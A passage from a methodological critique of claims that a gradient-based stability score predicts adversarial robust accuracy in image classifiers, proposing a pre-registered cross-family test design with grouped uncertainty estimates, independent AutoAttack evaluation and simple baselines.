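Training more copies of the same designs doesn't solve this. Suppose someone trains four designs with ten seeds each, and the seeds make little difference. If the stability score puts the four designs in the right order, it correctly orders all 600 pairs of networks with different designs. Even if it does no better than chance on the other 180 pairs, τ is 600/780, or 0.77. A test that treats the 40 networks as independent gives a p-value below one in a billion, although a random ordering of the designs would do this well one time in 24.

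Models that share code, training data or starting weights cause a milder form of the same problem. Talluri's ten models include two from Gowal's 2021 work and two from Rebuffi's, and the 40 pretrained networks in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* use only 19 architectures. Uncertainty estimates should keep related models together, for example by resampling whole groups instead of single models.

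### A test that could settle the claim

A convincing test would need at least six model families, with about ten designs or sizes in each. If a score had a 50% chance of beating a simple baseline in each family, the probability that it would beat the baseline in all six or in none would be 2/64, or about 0.03. With five families, the probability would be about 0.06. Each family should include both weakly and strongly defended models, so that the families overlap in robust accuracy and the test doesn't just compare two separate groups again.

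All the models should use the same training images, classes, resolution and adversarial threat model, and each should be trained with at least three seeds. Each family should have its own optimiser and augmentation, with equal effort spent on tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports much of this tuning for convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks, and its settings would be a good starting point.

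The researchers should publish the stability score, including its norm, search method and number of images, before they measure any robust accuracy. The predicted class's margin divided by the steepest slope found within ε, in the norm that matches the attack, is one reasonable choice because it corrects for scale. Taking the median over images prevents a few extreme values from dominating. A separate team should then run AutoAttack and any other attacks a particular model needs, including some that don't use gradients, so that the same masked gradient can't distort both measurements.

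The results should include τ within each family and, separately, τ for pairs of models from different families. The cross-family τ tests the claim directly, and it should be reported for the worst pair of families as well as on average. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* is an example to follow. It trains ten networks per setting and discards comparisons between settings in which the difference is no larger than the noise, which left only 328 of its 4,000 comparisons between network widths. It then reports each measure's worst case.

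To test whether stability predicts robust accuracy, the researchers would leave out each family in turn and predict its models' robust accuracy from the other five. They would then compare the errors with those of three baselines: the average robust accuracy of the other families, a rule based on clean accuracy, and a short attack that takes no more computing time than the stability score.

Accuracy under a short attack may be a hard predictor to improve on. In Bai and colleagues' results, ten-step PGD overestimates the two ResNets' accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 6.6 points. Subtracting 6.6 points from the transformer's ten-step result predicts 34.4% under AutoAttack, compared with a measured 35.5%. Clean accuracy would have been a much worse predictor, because the three networks are within 0.9 points of each other on clean images but up to 9.1 points apart under AutoAttack.
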